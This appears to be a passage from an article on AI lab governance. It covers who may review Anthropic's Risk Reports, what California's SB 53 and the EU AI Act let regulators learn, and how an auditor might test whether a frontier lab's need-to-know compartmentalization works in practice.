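Auditors would also need agreed methods. *AI Security Priorities*, which surveyed experts, ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among all the areas it considered, which suggests that existing protocols aren't good enough. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits to frontier labs, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation.

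### Who may review Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has voluntarily taken some steps towards outside review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust must also approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes to its policy, which makes it harder for management to pick sympathetic ones.

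A reviewer's usefulness depends on what Anthropic lets them read. The policy allows reviewers to see complete reports in some circumstances. They would then see more than most employees, who since July have received a version with minimal redactions. Reviewers with both versions would be the only people outside the company who could compare them and judge whether the redacted passages contain sensitive methods or only embarrassing facts.

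But the reports are about the dangers of Anthropic's models, and a reviewer would mostly judge whether the company's argument for their safety holds up. That argument depends little on whether ten people or a thousand know about a compute multiplier. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who have what Amodei calls "employee-like access", are better placed to test these restrictions. If one of them has an ordinary employee's account, the evaluator could try to open a restricted project's documents and record what happens. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has asked them to do this.

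### What regulators can find out

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

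The law is about catastrophes, and its reporting duties are narrow. Unauthorized access to model weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The theft of design details from a staff forum isn't reportable, so OpenAI, which didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion, would not have to tell California about a similar one today.

The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents and information from the developers of the most capable models, and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that don't comply. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models and the physical infrastructure they run on, and the code of practice adds the access rules for weights. The Commission could probably ask how a lab divides up its research, on the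 grounds that an insider who knows the training systems well is a threat to the weights.

The public might never hear the answer, because EU officials have to keep trade secrets confidential and a detailed map of a lab's compartments would certainly be one. If the Commission found that a lab didn't follow its need-to-know rule in practice, outsiders would learn of it only through a fine or some other public action.

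### No public test of compartmentalization

No known public audit has tested whether staff at a frontier lab know only what they need to know. The closest thing is probably simulated attacks by outside firms. OpenAI hired SpecterOps for this, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulations of insider threats. Neither company has published results showing how far a tester got from one team's secrets to another's.

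An auditor could easily do part of the test by comparing the list of people approved for a project with the record of who had opened its files, without having to read the files themselves. A long list of unapproved readers would be strong evidence that the restrictions had failed.

That would miss whatever people had learned in conversation. Questioning staff could reveal some of it, but a random sample can easily miss a small group. Suppose a lab says that 20 of its 1,000 employees know a method, when 49 of the other 980 also know it. If the auditor picks 60 of the 980 at random and they all answer honestly, the chance of missing all 49 is only about 4%. If just five of the 980 know, the chance of missing them all is about 73%, and any one of them could leak the method.

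The questions would also have to be vague enough not to reveal the method to staff who don't know it. Staff who said they had heard something they shouldn't have would be admitting to a breach of the rules, perhaps a colleague's as well as their own. After the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, few would be eager to do that unless the auditor promised to keep their names from management.
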